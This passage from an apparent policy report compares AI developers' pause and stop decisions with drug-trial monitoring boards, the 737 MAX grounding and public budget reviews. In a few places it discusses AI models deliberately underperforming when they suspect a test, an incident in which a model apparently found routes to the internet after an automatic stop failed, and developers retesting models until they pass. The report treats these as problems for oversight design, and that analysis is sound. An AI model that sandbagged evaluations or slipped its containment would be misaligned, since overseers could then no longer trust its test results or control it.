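| Dissent | None published | None published |
| Cost | "A real competitive cost", with no figure | At least six weeks |
| Restart condition | Close the gap and do more red-teaming, with no stated pass mark | A review in January, with no stated measure |

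The criterion should be dated, so readers can see whether the company wrote it before or after the event. The evidence should include results that weighed against the decision. To show the effects of the decision, the company could publish chip-hours, days of delay and the number of users affected, and give lost revenue as a range if an exact figure would help competitors.

The record should name the person or body that made the decision and whoever could have overruled it, and note whether the latter reviewed it. This would answer Weissman's complaint about OpenAI, because the record would show whether the company's safety committee had ever changed a decision.

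Companies are most likely to resist the entry on dissent, though much of the material for it already exists. OpenAI documents its advisory group's decisions and reasoning. Anthropic sends internal feedback on each Risk Report to its board and the Trust. Either company could publish the strongest objection and the company's reply without naming the employee who objected. Staff might write less frankly if they expected publication, so the company could instead publish a summary and have an embedded evaluator read the originals and confirm that it is fair.

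An evaluator could do the same for other secret entries. In the cryptography case, the public record might give the date of the request and the companies' answer, and an evaluator with the right clearance could check the evidence.

The record would also have to include decisions to continue after someone had seriously proposed stopping. A company that published only its stops would look careful even if it had overruled many warnings. If both kinds of decision had been recorded, an investigator of the Hugging Face attack could have looked up whether anyone at OpenAI had objected to running that model without monitoring, and who had answered them.

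## Comparisons with clinical trials and aviation safety

Clinical trials and aviation are useful comparisons because both fields have had written rules for stopping and restarting for decades. An outside board can advise a company to end a drug trial early, and a regulator can ground an aircraft until the manufacturer has fixed it. AI developers could copy parts of both procedures, but others depend on conditions that AI doesn't meet.

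### How a monitoring board stops a drug trial

In a typical drug trial, researchers randomly give some patients the new drug and others a placebo, an inactive copy. Neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking which. This secrecy keeps the comparison fair, but it also means the people running the trial might not notice if the drug were killing patients.

Many trials therefore have a data monitoring committee, an outside group that reviews the results as they come in and advises the company or agency responsible for the trial to continue, change or stop it. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), the committee is often the only group that can see how the drug compares with the placebo while the trial is running.

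The sponsor usually appoints and pays the committee's members, so the FDA recommends safeguards for their independence. Members should have no other financial ties to the sponsor or its direct competitors and no other role in the trial. People with strong known views about the treatment are usually unsuitable. The committee and the sponsor agree a charter before anyone looks at the results, ideally before the first patient enrols. The charter sets the meeting dates, the data the committee will see and the criteria for stopping early.

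A committee can recommend stopping a trial because the drug is harmful, because it clearly works, or because the trial is unlikely to show anything. The FDA usually expects less proof of harm than of benefit. The sponsor makes the final decision but almost always accepts the committee's advice, according to *Lecture 4* (2023) from a University of Washington course on trial statistics.

### Why repeated looks need a stricter test

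Researchers conventionally call a difference between two groups significant if luck alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. A single test of a useless drug therefore has a 5% chance of finding a significant difference. If researchers test the accumulating results five times and stop at the first significant difference, the chance rises to about 14%. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, put it at 19% for ten tests and 53% for 1,000. The chance rises because results fluctuate randomly, and each test is another opportunity to catch them at an extreme.

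The remedy is to demand stronger evidence at each look. Statisticians measure the evidence with z, the difference between the groups divided by the typical size of a chance difference. A single test needs a z of 1.96 in either direction. In 1979, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed boundaries that start very high and then fall. These are the boundaries for five evenly spaced looks:

| Look | Share of the data | z needed to stop | How often luck alone produces a z this large |
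|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.84% |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 4.1% |

At the first of five looks at the data, researchers stop only for a difference that chance would produce about once in 200,000 trials. By the last look, the requirement is only slightly stricter than in a trial that nobody had monitored. The chance of a false alarm across all five looks stays at 5%. The boundary at each look, in standard errors, is 4.56 divided by the square root of the look's number. This means one group must be ahead by the same total number of patients every time, which is much harder with a fifth of the data than with all of it.

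Monitoring this way requires few extra patients. In one University of Washington example with four looks at the data, a trial needs 168 patients per group, compared with 165 if nobody looks early. Pocock's rule, which uses the same z threshold at every look, needs 195.

The choice of stopping rule can decide a trial's result. Pocock describes a lymphoma trial in which, at the fifth look, tumours had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on one drug combination and 23 of 67 on another. The difference, a z of about 2.06, would be significant under O'Brien and Fleming's boundary of 2.04 but not under Pocock's, which is 2.41 for five looks. Researchers who chose their rule after seeing the data could have reported either conclusion.

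### A trial that stopped because the drugs were killing people

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The FDA had approved drugs that suppressed these beats, and many doctors assumed the drugs also saved lives. Some thought it unethical to give patients a placebo. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested the assumption. Its investigators were so confident that they proposed testing only for benefit, but the monitoring board later added an equally strict boundary for harm.

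In September 1988 the board approved that plan and then looked at the results. One group had 19 sudden deaths and cardiac arrests among 571 patients, and the other had 3 among 576. The board had chosen not to know which group was taking the drugs. The difference gave a z-score of 3.43, which would have crossed the plan's boundary of 3.22, but the plan was not yet in force when the data came in. The board decided it was too early to stop the trial, whichever group was on placebo.

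By April 1989 there had been 48 such events, 35 of them in the same group. The z-statistic was 3.22, above the stopping boundary, which fell as data accumulated and was then 2.97. The board asked which group this was and learned that its patients were taking the drugs. After ruling out mislabelled pills, a failure of random assignment and a problem confined to one type of patient, the board ended the testing of two drugs, encainide and flecainide.

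The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) found that 56 of the 730 patients on these two drugs had died within about ten months, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo. Trials that stop early tend to exaggerate effects, but a fuller analysis in 1991 found a similar difference, with 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo (Heart Rhythm Society, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*). *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) reports the manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 Americans were taking the two drugs when the news came out.

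The board's decision not to know which group was which may have led to more deaths. Between the two meetings, 16 patients on the drugs and 10 on placebo died suddenly or had a cardiac arrest. The University of Washington lecture concludes that monitoring boards should always know which group is which, because otherwise they spend their time on hypothetical cases and rely more on their preconceptions.

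The drugs did suppress irregular heartbeats, which was the measure the FDA had used to approve them. AI developers rely on similar indirect measures, such as how often a model refuses requests in jailbreak tests, but the outcome that matters is the number of attacks people carry out with the model's help. A higher refusal rate probably reduces that number, but CAST's doctors had also thought it safe to assume that suppressing irregular heartbeats would save lives.

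### Testing a model until it passes

Researchers who keep looking for a benefit will eventually find one by luck. An AI developer that repeats a safety test until its model passes makes a similar error. Suppose an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, and the developer tries up to five times with new questions. If the results are independent, the chance that the model passes at least once is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. The equivalent figure for a drug trial is lower, at 14%, because each look at the trial includes the data from earlier looks. To keep the total chance at 5%, the developer could use a test that an unsafe model passes by luck only 1% of the time, or judge the model on the combined results of all five attempts.

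A developer that repairs a model between tests has good reason to test again, because the repaired model is different. But it needs new questions, because a model trained on the old ones may have learned only how to answer them. GPT-6.2 Astra may well be a real improvement on GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back, but to judge that, outsiders would need to know how many versions the company tested in between and whether it changed the tests.

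*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (2025), a guide to reporting randomised trials, includes an item on explaining any interim analyses and stopping guidelines. An AI developer's safety report could likewise state how many times the company ran each test, what it changed between runs and how the failed versions scored.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If a harmless model has a 5% chance of failing each of 20 independent checks, it has a 64% chance of failing at least one. False alarms matter less when they lead only to a short pause, for the same reason that the FDA accepts weaker proof of harm. Before scrapping a model worth billions, though, a developer should confirm the result with a different test.

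### What AI developers could copy from trial boards

A developer could agree on a charter with an outside monitor before a training run starts. The charter might schedule a review after each quarter of the planned compute is used, name the tests, and set the results at which the monitor would recommend stopping. The developer could still reject the recommendation, as a drug company can, but it could promise to publish the rejection. The evaluators now embedded at Anthropic could serve as the monitor. A charter would also make late changes to the rules, such as Anthropic's July revision of its threshold for automated research, easier to notice.

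A committee can hide trial results from a sponsor, but nobody can hide a model's behaviour from the company that builds it. The monitor could instead keep its test questions secret so that engineers couldn't train the model to answer them. The FDA's advice to avoid appointing people with strong views would be harder to follow, because many people qualified to judge a frontier model have taken public positions on AI risk.

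### What does not carry over from drug trials

CAST could detect harm because deaths were common. About 3% of patients on placebo died within ten months, so a higher death rate on the drugs was soon visible. A developer can randomly give some users a new model and compare them with the rest. This works for common effects such as emotional dependence, but it cannot measure the risk of a rare catastrophe. If 1,500 people used a model without a disaster, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence only that the risk was below about 1 in 500 per user.

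Researchers can also run randomised trials of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. But new models can make such a trial outdated before it ends, as happened with Anthropic's biology trial. A drug stays the same throughout a trial, whereas a developer may change a model's training, tools and filters several times in a few months. Each change makes the earlier evidence less relevant.

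Trial researchers also agree on one main outcome, which Pocock recommends because a trial with several outcomes is likely to produce some significant results and some that are not. AI developers have to watch for cyberattacks, biological weapons and models acting without permission, and improvement in one area is not evidence that another is safe. Even within biology, outside testers disagreed about whether GPT-6.2 Astra had become more dangerous. A charter for an AI model would therefore need a separate stopping rule for each danger.

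The hardest difference to overcome is that a model may behave differently when it suspects a test. In a blinded drug trial, patients don't know whether they are taking the drug, so their expectations affect both groups equally, and the drug cannot respond to being observed. A model can underperform on purpose, so its test results might not reflect its behavior in ordinary use. Monitors should therefore also examine records of that use, where the model has less reason to suspect a test.

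### How regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed shortly after taking off from Jakarta. The aircraft had a new function called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The sensor was faulty, so MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, and the crew could not regain control.

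Within a week of the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator responsible for approving the design, decided that it had to act. It ordered airlines to use a revised emergency procedure but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019 a second 737 MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed after taking off from Addis Ababa. The two crashes killed 346 people, according to AIAA's *737 Max Cleared to Fly by FAA* (2020).

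China grounded the aircraft on 11 March and the European Union on 12 March. The FAA grounded it on 13 March, after satellite data and physical evidence from the crash site pointed to a possible link between the accidents (FAA, 2020). It did not wait for investigators to establish the cause.

The FAA required much stronger evidence before it would let the aircraft fly again. It identified seven problems and specified what Boeing and others had to achieve for each.

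| Problem | Correction |
|---|---|
| One faulty sensor could set off MCAS | The software compares two sensors |
| MCAS pushed the nose down again and again | It can act only once each time the angle becomes too high |
| Repeated pushes could overpower the pilots | A limit leaves the pilots enough control |
| Crews could not manage the failure | Eight new or revised procedures, and more training |
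| A warning that the sensors disagreed worked only on aircraft with an optional display | The warning works on every 737 MAX |
| A very rare computer fault could require a quick response from the pilots | A monitor detects wrong commands and shuts them down |
| A repair shop had missed a badly calibrated sensor | An independent check after repairs, and a sensor test on each aircraft |

More than 40 FAA staff worked on the review full-time, spending over 60,000 hours on it and analysing more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's flight and simulator tests. A separate board of experts who had played no part in the original approval checked the corrections for the FAA, and other countries' regulators made their own assessments.

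The FAA lifted the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX on 18 November 2020, after 20 months. Levin (2020), in *FAA gives Boeing 737 Max the green light to fly again*, calls it the longest grounding of a jetliner in US history. Airlines still had to complete the modifications and training before carrying passengers, and FAA inspectors would individually check every 737 MAX built during the grounding (FAA, 2020).

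### What AI developers could copy from aviation

The FAA's list of faults is a good model for a restart condition because it paired each fault with a result that someone could check. OpenAI set no pass mark for the red-teaming it required before ending its September pause. An aviation-style condition would have listed each route to the internet that the tests uncovered, its repair, and the outside reviewer who confirmed that the repair worked.

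The FAA also required that the aircraft's safety after a foreseeable failure of the tail-tilting system not depend on how quickly the crew reacted. After the first crash, it had instead changed the emergency procedure, which relied on the crew. The response to OpenAI's September incident had the same weakness, because it depended entirely on staff once the automatic stop had failed. A developer that followed the FAA's principle would not restart until an automatic stop had worked in realistic trials, including some in which another component failed.

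These practices would not give AI the enforcement that aviation has. Every airliner needs an airworthiness certificate, so a regulator can ground every aircraft of one type in its jurisdiction with a single order. In most countries no authority licenses AI models, and no order could recall a model whose weights are public. Licensing also does not guarantee safety. The FAA certified the 737 MAX in 2017 after delegating much of the work to Boeing employees, and it did not ground the aircraft after the first crash, although it had the power to do so.

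Aviation investigators also have much better evidence. Airliners carry flight recorders, the same design makes thousands of similar flights, and engineers can usually trace a failure to a part or a few lines of software. Boeing could rewrite the rule that made MCAS act repeatedly. An AI developer cannot find one line that caused a behaviour, so it normally has to retrain the model and test whether the behaviour has gone.

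AI has few accident records comparable to aviation's, though it could have more. Investigators linked the two 737 MAX crashes within three days because they could compare data from both flights. An independent investigator with the complete logs of the July 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic could look for a shared cause, such as similar training environments. The incident reports that California requires are much less useful to an investigator than the original logs.

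## Comparisons with health, defence and science budgets

Monitoring boards and aviation regulators stop things that may be dangerous. Public bodies also have to stop paying for things that are safe but cost too much for what they achieve. England's health service, the Pentagon and NASA do this under published rules, and AI developers could borrow from each set of rules when deciding which projects keep their compute.

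### What England pays for a year of healthy life

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which new medicines the National Health Service (NHS) in England should pay for. It measures their benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in perfect health, and a year in poorer health counts as a fraction of one. Researchers derive the fractions mainly by asking members of the public how many years of life they would give up to avoid particular health problems.

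Suppose a new drug gives each patient four more years of life at a quality of 0.75, which is three quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), and costs £90,000 more than the current treatment. Dividing the extra cost by the extra health gives £30,000 per QALY. For about 20 years, NICE's normal limit was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. It raised the range to £25,000 to £35,000 in April 2026 (NICE, 2026). Its committees can choose the acceptable figure within that range, as Bean, Monteil and Hewitt note in *How Have NICE Committees Applied the New Cost Effectiveness Thresholds*. For very rare diseases, NICE accepts £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY because drugs for tiny groups of patients are hard to develop and test.

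NICE recommends 91% of the medicines it evaluates, around 70 a year, and expects the higher range to add three to five a year. The limit can have an effect even when the approval rate is high, because a company that knows the limit in advance can lower its price until the drug meets it.

A health minister, Baroness Merron, told Parliament that the government had agreed to raise the limit as part of a trade deal on medicines with the United States, according to Parallel Parliament's *Prescription Drugs* (2026). NICE could not make the change until the health secretary directed it to, and it accepted that an elected government should set spending levels in a tax-funded service. Even a precise published criterion can therefore change for reasons unrelated to the evidence, though in this case the public could see who changed it and why.

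### How one patient's treatment costs another's

The NHS has a limited budget, so money for a new drug has to come out of other care. Health economists call this displacement. (In the case of a developer that pauses, the same word refers to the harm that rivals would cause anyway.)

Suppose 200 patients a year need the £90,000 drug. Treating them costs £18 million and produces 600 QALYs. If the NHS gains one QALY for every £15,000 it spends on its existing services, the same £18 million would have produced 1,200 QALYs. Other patients would lose twice as much health as the 200 gain, through longer waits, fewer nurses or cancelled operations. The drug would have to cost no more than £45,000 per patient for the health gained to make up for the health lost.

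The £15,000 is close to researchers' estimates. Karl Claxton and colleagues calculated in 2015 that the NHS gained a QALY for roughly every £13,000 of extra spending. Huseyin Naci and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2024 that the drugs NICE recommended between 2000 and 2020 had cost the NHS £75 billion and produced about 3.75 million QALYs. They estimated that existing services could have produced about 5 million with the same money. These figures depend on statistical comparisons of how health varies with spending, since nobody records which patients went without care. If they are roughly right, NICE's limit was too high even before it rose.

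### Why withdrawing a treatment is harder than refusing one

Few patients are taking a new drug when NICE refuses it, but NICE's guidance usually lets them continue until they and their doctors decide to stop. NHS England did the same in 2015 with the Cancer Drugs Fund, which paid for drugs that the NHS did not routinely offer. The fund was overspending and NHS England dropped many of its treatments, but it kept paying for patients who were already receiving them.

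Older treatments are harder to remove. In 2019 NHS England told hospitals to stop or restrict 17 procedures that it thought did little good for most patients, such as surgery for snoring. Michael Anderson and colleagues later compared these procedures with others and found that the programme had not sped up the decline in their use in its first year.

Withdrawing a service is hard partly because the people who lose from it know who they are, as GPT-4o's users did, while the people who would gain from the savings do not. A company that wants the NHS to buy a new drug has to supply the evidence, but when the NHS wants to drop an old treatment, it has to show that the treatment is poor value, often without good trials. The savings are also uncertain, because cancelling an operation frees little money unless the hospital finds other work for the surgeons and the operating theatre.

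Chips are easier to reassign than surgeons, so an AI developer that closes a service recovers more of its cost than a health system does. The other two obstacles also apply to AI, but a developer can reduce them by deciding before launch what evidence would justify a product's continued compute, and by closing the product to new users before shutting it down.

### The Nunn-McCurdy Act

The US Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982 originally only required the Pentagon to report large cost overruns on major weapons. Since 2009, Congress has also required a presumption that programmes with the worst overruns will end, which puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue them.

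Under the Nunn-McCurdy Act, a breach depends on a weapon's unit cost, which is usually the total cost of development, purchase and construction divided by the number of weapons. A breach is critical if this figure rises at least 25% above the current baseline or 50% above the original one. Congress added the original baseline in 2006 because the Pentagon could otherwise avoid a breach by updating its estimate. The change put 11 programmes that had been within the limits in breach, according to *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*, a Congressional Research Service report for legislators.

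After a critical breach, the Pentagon must find the cause and estimate the cost of continuing the programme unchanged, continuing it with reduced requirements, and switching to an alternative. Under the U.S. Code, the defence secretary must then terminate the programme unless the secretary certifies, within 60 days of a required cost report, that it meets five conditions. A programme that survives loses its most recent formal approval. The Pentagon must restructure it to address the cause of the overrun, and normally cannot sign new contracts for the programme until approving it again.

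Unit cost can be misleading. The Pentagon once cut its order for a small bomb from 24,000 to 12,600 because it expected to need fewer. The price of each bomb fell from $24,000 to $23,000, but the development costs were spread over about half as many bombs, so the official unit cost rose 17% and breached the lower threshold of 15%. Managers can also plan around the limits. One reportedly reduced a planned purchase from 105 helicopters to 58 to avoid a critical breach.

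### The Sentinel missile

The best-known recent breach involved Sentinel, the nuclear missile due to replace the Minuteman III, which entered service in 1970. In January 2024 the Air Force told Congress that the unit cost had risen at least 37%, from $118 million to $162 million in 2020 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

That July, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, William LaPlante, certified that Sentinel met all five conditions. The Department of Defense estimated that a modified programme would cost $140.9 billion in total, 81% more than its September 2020 estimate. Most of the increase came from the silos, the launch centres and the work of converting them. Without changes, Sentinel was projected to cost about $160 billion, according to Military Times' *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (2026).

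LaPlante withdrew the approval for full development that Sentinel had received in 2020, and the Air Force began to restructure the programme. It has since abandoned its plan to convert the old silos as unachievable and intends to build new ones, according to The Vanguard USA's *Sentinel ICBM review reopens as Air Force turns to new silos*. It hopes to win a new approval by the end of 2026, but Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* reported in September that new cost figures were not ready, more than two years after the Pentagon certified that Sentinel was worth its cost.

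The condition that no cheaper alternative exists is weaker than it sounds, because it covers only alternatives that meet the military requirement. Congress requires the Air Force to keep at least 400 land-based missiles on alert. Some critics think the United States could do without these missiles because its submarines are hard to attack, but that option could not meet a requirement for land-based missiles. Extending the life of the Minuteman III might have met it. The Air Force rejected this as a long-term solution, but delays to the replacement, Sentinel, may keep the Minuteman III in service until 2050, 14 years longer than planned, according to Military Times' *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks* (2026).

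### How often a breach ends a programme

The Congressional Research Service counted 24 critical breaches from 2007 to 2015 and named three programmes from those years that the Pentagon ended after such a breach: a reconnaissance helicopter, a presidential helicopter and a military radio. That is one cancellation for every eight breaches. The service also named a naval missile defence programme that ended in 2001.

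The *Fact Sheet* from the watchdog group POGO gives a slightly different figure of four cancellations among 37 programmes. The 37 are actually breaches, 13 of them of the less serious kind, and some programmes breached more than once. But POGO is right that cancellation is rare. It blames the defence secretary's freedom to approve the department's own programmes, and wants Congress to vote before a programme can continue.

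A programme can also survive a breach and fail later. The control software for GPS satellites, known as OCX, breached the limits in 2016 but continued. The Pentagon cancelled it in April 2026, after tests with the rest of the GPS system revealed problems that the contractor could not fix in time. By then it had cost about $6.27 billion, up from an earlier projection of $3.7 billion, according to DefenseScoop (2026). A demanding test might have revealed these problems much earlier.

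The Pentagon reported an average of 2.4 Nunn-McCurdy breaches a year over the decade from 2012, down from about 5.7 a year over the 13 years from 1997, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025). The law may have made managers more careful, but few analysts credit it with the fall. Other possible causes are tighter budgets, better estimates and fewer new programmes.

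### NASA's Senior Review

NASA's spacecraft often outlast their planned missions. A probe designed to work for two years may still be sending back good data after ten, but each extra year of operation costs money that could pay for something new. US law requires NASA to assess the costs and benefits of mission extensions every three years, in a process called the Senior Review.

The team for each NASA mission seeking an extension submits a proposal setting out the science it would do next and the cost. Panels of scientists from outside the mission grade the proposals, and NASA's managers use the grades to decide which missions continue and with how much money. The review gives no credit for what a spacecraft cost to build, which avoids the sunk cost problem. It favours working spacecraft because running one is much cheaper than launching another. The US National Academies reported in 2016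 that about three-quarters of NASA's operating science missions were in extensions, and that these extensions used about 12% of its science budget.

In the planetary science review that ended in April 2022, more than 50 reviewers assessed eight missions, and NASA extended all of them. Most received three more years. OSIRIS-REx, which was bringing a sample from an asteroid back to Earth, received nine years so that it could travel to a second asteroid. InSight, a Mars lander whose solar panels were covered in dust, was extended only to the end of 2022 unless its power lasted longer, and it stopped communicating that December.

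A review can save money without ending a project. In 2014 NASA rejected the Spitzer Space Telescope team's requested budget, then kept the telescope running after the team offered a cheaper plan. But the review panels have no power over the total budget. In May 2025 the White House proposed ending dozens of NASA's science missions, including working ones such as New Horizons, the probe that flew past Pluto. Congress rejected most of the cuts in January 2026.

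### A cost trigger for AI projects

An AI developer could copy the Nunn-McCurdy trigger with few changes. When approving a project, it would record how much compute the project should need and keep that figure even if it later approved a new estimate.

Suppose a developer approves a model that should take 40 million accelerator-hours, or $80 million at $2 an hour. The team later raises its estimate to 49 million, and then to 60 million. Each increase is about 22% of the previous estimate, so neither would reach a 25% limit. But the final estimate is 50% above the original, which triggers the review. Without the original baseline, a team could keep raising its estimate by 22% at a time without triggering a review.

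From that point, the chips would return to the common pool on a fixed date unless someone certified that the project should keep them. The Pentagon's five conditions would suit that certification fairly well.

| What the Pentagon must certify | What an AI developer could certify |
|---|---|
| The programme is essential to national security | The company has a stated goal that it cannot meet without the project |
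| No cheaper alternative meets the requirement | A smaller, older or rented model would not do the job |
| Independent cost analysts find the new estimate reasonable | Staff outside the project have checked the new compute estimate |
| The programme matters more than those that will lose money to it | The project is worth more than the named projects that will lose chips to it |
| Its managers can control the cost | The team has found the cause of the overrun and dealt with it |

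The condition about other programmes is the most useful because it shows opportunity cost by identifying which teams would lose chips, so their managers can object before the decision. Without it, those teams would be as anonymous as the patients who lose care when a health service pays for a new drug.

The record of Nunn-McCurdy suggests two changes if it were applied to AI. LaPlante's department judged its own programme, which invites escalating commitment, so whoever approved an AI project should not sign the certificate. The board could sign it for the largest projects. The process also has to be much faster. The Pentagon can take up to 255 days to issue a certificate after first reasonably suspecting a critical breach, and a 60-day training run would be over by then. A developer would need to forecast the total cost every week or so and decide within days.

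A cost trigger would not flag a project that stays within its budget but is no longer worth having. OpenAI closed Sora partly because it wanted the chips for something else, and it could have wanted them even if Sora had cost exactly what the company expected.

### Comparing projects at regular intervals

A Senior Review for compute could fill this gap. Every quarter, the team behind each research project or product would submit a short proposal in a standard format, stating what it expected to achieve next, how much compute it needed, and what it could do with, for example, 30% less. Managers could then see what the last part of each allocation was worth, which they need to know to apply the rule for dividing compute. Projects with the weakest case for their next accelerator-hour would shrink or close, regardless of how much had already been spent on them.

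An AI developer would have more trouble finding reviewers than NASA does. A planetary scientist can judge a Mars mission without learning any trade secrets, but an outside AI researcher would have to see designs that the developer hides from its rivals. Staff from other teams could see the designs, but they compete for the same chips. The developer could form a panel of evaluators who already work inside the company and senior staff whose projects were not under review in that round. It could also tell each team its grade and the reasons, as NASA does, so that a team facing closure could propose a cheaper plan.

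### What AI budgets lack

NICE can compare a cancer drug with a treatment for arthritis because it measures the benefits of both in QALYs. AI has no common unit for comparing the benefits of different projects. Revenue works for paid products, but it leaves out what free users gain and most of the value of safety research. A developer could use QALYs for medical tools, and NICE has already given conditional approval to AI software that helps doctors find fractures on X-rays. But nobody knows how many QALYs to assign to a better coding assistant or to an experiment that explains why a model gives deceptive answers.

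NASA reviews its planetary missions separately from its space telescopes, so no panel has to rank a Mars rover against Hubble. An AI developer could likewise have its safety research projects compete for compute only with each other. Its leaders would still have to decide how much compute safety research should get in total, because a panel can't settle that by grading proposals.

AI's costs and value also change much faster than those of drugs or missiles. NICE kept the same cost-effectiveness range for two decades and NASA reviews its missions every three years, but an AI model that justified its compute in January may have a free competitor by autumn. Falling prices can hide an overrun. If the 40-million-hour project grew to 60 million hours while the rental price fell from $2 to $1.30 an hour, its cost would drop from $80 million to $78 million, and a trigger measured in dollars would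 not fire. A developer should therefore track hours to check whether the team's estimates are reliable, and dollars to check whether the project is still worth its price.

The most serious gap concerns people outside the budget. When NICE approves an expensive drug, the patients who lose out are mostly NHS patients too, and the same government answers to them. An AI project can harm people who have no connection with the developer. Suppose a health chatbot gives 100,000 users 0.001 QALYs each, or 100 QALYs in total, but criminals use the same model to shut down a hospital's computers, and patients lose 150 QALYs because of the delays. The developer's own review would probably count the users' gain but leave out the patients' larger loss.

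Adding expected harm to the ranking would help, but a sufficiently profitable project could still win compute despite the danger it creates for others. A separate safety condition that projects must meet before they can compete for compute prevents this. NASA has such a rule to protect other worlds from contamination. In 2017 it sent its Cassini probe to burn up in Saturn's atmosphere while the instruments were still returning data. The probe was running out of fuel, and without control it might one day have hit a moon that could support life and contaminated it with microbes from Earth.
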